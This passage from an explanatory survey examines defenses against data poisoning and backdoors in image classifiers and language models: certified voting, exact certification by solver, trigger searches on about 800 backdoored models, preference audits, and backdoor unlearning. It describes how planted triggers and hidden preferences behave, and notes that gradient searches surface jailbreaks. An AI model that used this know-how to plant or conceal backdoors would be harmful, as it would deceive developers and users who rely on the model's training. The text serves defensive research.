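| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |

A classifier can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the data can support thousands of classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers at most nine examples for half the pictures, while Yang and colleagues' backdoor needed only 20. An ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the owner would also lose at least 25 percentage points of accuracy.

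The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest annotator might. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 250 parts, this version classified 90.33% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the guarantee for half of them covered 124 changed labels.

### Why voting is costly for large models

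Training time may not be the main obstacle, because each classifier trains on only a fraction of the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced the size of each network as they added more. On a version of ImageNet with small pictures, one large network took 5.3 hours to train, while 16 smaller ones took 2.9 hours in total. But every classifier has to process every input, so classifying 50,000 pictures took 14 seconds with the single network and 78 seconds with the 16.

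The larger drawback is that each model can learn less from its part of the data. Wang and Feizi's rule of thumb is that the number of parts a dataset can support equals its total size divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a network needed 1,000 pictures to do a task acceptably, 50,000 pictures would support about 50 parts.

This defense would be hard to apply to a language model. A guarantee against 250 planted documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, would require at least 500 models and would cover only answers on which they all agreed. If a developer divided Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text among 500 models, each would get about 12 billion. Keeping the total size the same would mean replacing one model of 7 billion parameters with 500 models of about 14 million each, which would be far less capable. Long answers are also hard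 to put to a vote, because two models rarely write the same paragraph.

Later methods improve the guarantee somewhat. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several overlapping training sets. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting with the learning method that needs the least data is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. If the conjecture is right, large gains must come from models that learn from fewer examples.

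The May 2025 guidance also recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. That reasoning fails if all the models train on the same poisoned dataset, and the proof works only because the models train on separate data.

### Finding the exact worst case

If a guarantee covers 35 planted examples, an attack with 36 could still fail, because the proof assumes that every planted example flips a vote, and in a real attack some might not. In researchers' terms, voting is a sound certification method, because all its guarantees are true, but not a complete one, because it doesn't find every guarantee that holds.

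*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's possible changes, every step of training and the final test as one large set of equations and constraints. A general-purpose solver then searches for the most damaging change and tries to prove that nothing worse is possible. The method analyses one model trained in the ordinary way, so it doesn't require voting among several models. The result applies only to training that starts from the same weights and uses the examples in the same order.

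So far the method works only at a tiny scale. The models had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove the exact worst case only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The solver doesn't have to try them all, but its work still grows quickly as the attacker changes more labels. When it ran out of time, it gave a valid upper limit on the damage, which may have been higher than the actual worst case.

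Exact results on small problems can show how much the faster methods exaggerate the danger. In these experiments, earlier methods for ordinary training could not guarantee that the model would get even one test example right. The solver also finds the worst attack. On a medical dataset, it found a way to change 50 of 320 training values that stopped the model from settling on a stable solution.

### Looking for a backdoor after training

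An auditor who can't inspect the training data can still examine the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tested this on models poisoned with hidden preferences. They asked each model directly about its favourite things and had another model judge the answers. The answers raised suspicion in every test of a model that favoured Reagan, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method worked much worse on a backdoored model, which favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. An automated auditing program that holds longer conversations barely distinguished either poisoned model from a clean one.

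Finding the trigger would be stronger evidence. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test methods for finding triggers. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The auditor doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

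Three methods use gradients to search for text that produces the unwanted behaviour, but none of them found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has poisoned it. An auditor who relied on these methods could mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor and miss the real backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, so the test shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger among the candidates, not think of it unaided. A list of single tokens can include every one-token trigger, but there would be about 14 trillion candidates for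 three-token phrases drawn from the same list.

The search takes about 3.6 million test prompts per model. That is feasible for someone who has the weights, but at 1,000 queries a day it would take an outside customer almost ten years.

A high rank can also mislead. In one model, a typical random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time, and in another the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced the number of false leads with a check that requires access to the model's weights. It measures how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on those weights for a given input. Planted triggers usually lowered this measure more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates that lowered it by at least a fifth removed most of the false leads and almost none of the planted triggers.

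Some backdoors were easier to detect. A model trained to react to several phrases for Joe Biden also reacted to the names of other American presidents, so an auditor wouldn't need the exact phrase. Other backdoors had no inserted trigger and made the model speak negatively about a person whenever that person came up, so an auditor would have to suspect the right person.

Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on a test of truthfulness than matched clean models. They recommend watching for such differences, but their auditor has no matched clean models to compare against. A developer that keeps earlier versions of its own model could make a similar comparison.

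### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters that each contained several backdoors, and trained each model to ignore one trigger by placing it in ordinary text that continued normally. This often weakened other backdoors too. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect, although longer clean training had made Souly and colleagues' backdoors fade.

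Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. In their tests, the effect depended on how similar the backdoors were. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. The same team made all the backdoors and gave each a trigger of three unusual words, whereas an attacker's backdoor might have little in common with the ones a developer chooses.

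### What each defence assumes and costs

| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Sources were sound when they signed | Record-keeping, and the loss of unsigned web text if the rule is strict |
| Cap per source | The attacker controls few sources | Useful text from large sites |
| Outlier and loss-based filters | Poison stands out in the model's features or loss | Clean data, sometimes a large share |
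| SAGE | A few confirmed poisons resemble the rest | Expert inspection, and up to 2% of images in the CIFAR-10 tests |
| Voting | Fewer planted examples than the guarantee covers | Accuracy, and running every model for every answer |
| Exact certification | A fixed starting point and order of training | Up to an hour for a linear model with a few hundred examples |
| Trigger search | Access to the weights, a known fear and the trigger on the list | Millions of test prompts for each model |
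| Removing a backdoor of one's own | The attacker's backdoor is similar | Extra training |

Some of these defences can stop attacks that others miss. A cap per source has to be very strict to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger, but word counts or rewriting may remove the trigger. The hidden preferences of Phantom Transfer survive rewriting and word counts, but they appear to need a large share of the dataset, which a cap could prevent.

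Poison that looks like ordinary prose and comes from many sources is the hardest case for these defenses. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes one example, a backdoor triggered by a company's name. A filter would find no odd strings, and an auditor would have to guess both the company and the planted command. But the attack needed far more documents than a simple backdoor does, so limiting how much text unknown sources can contribute may protect better than improving the filter.
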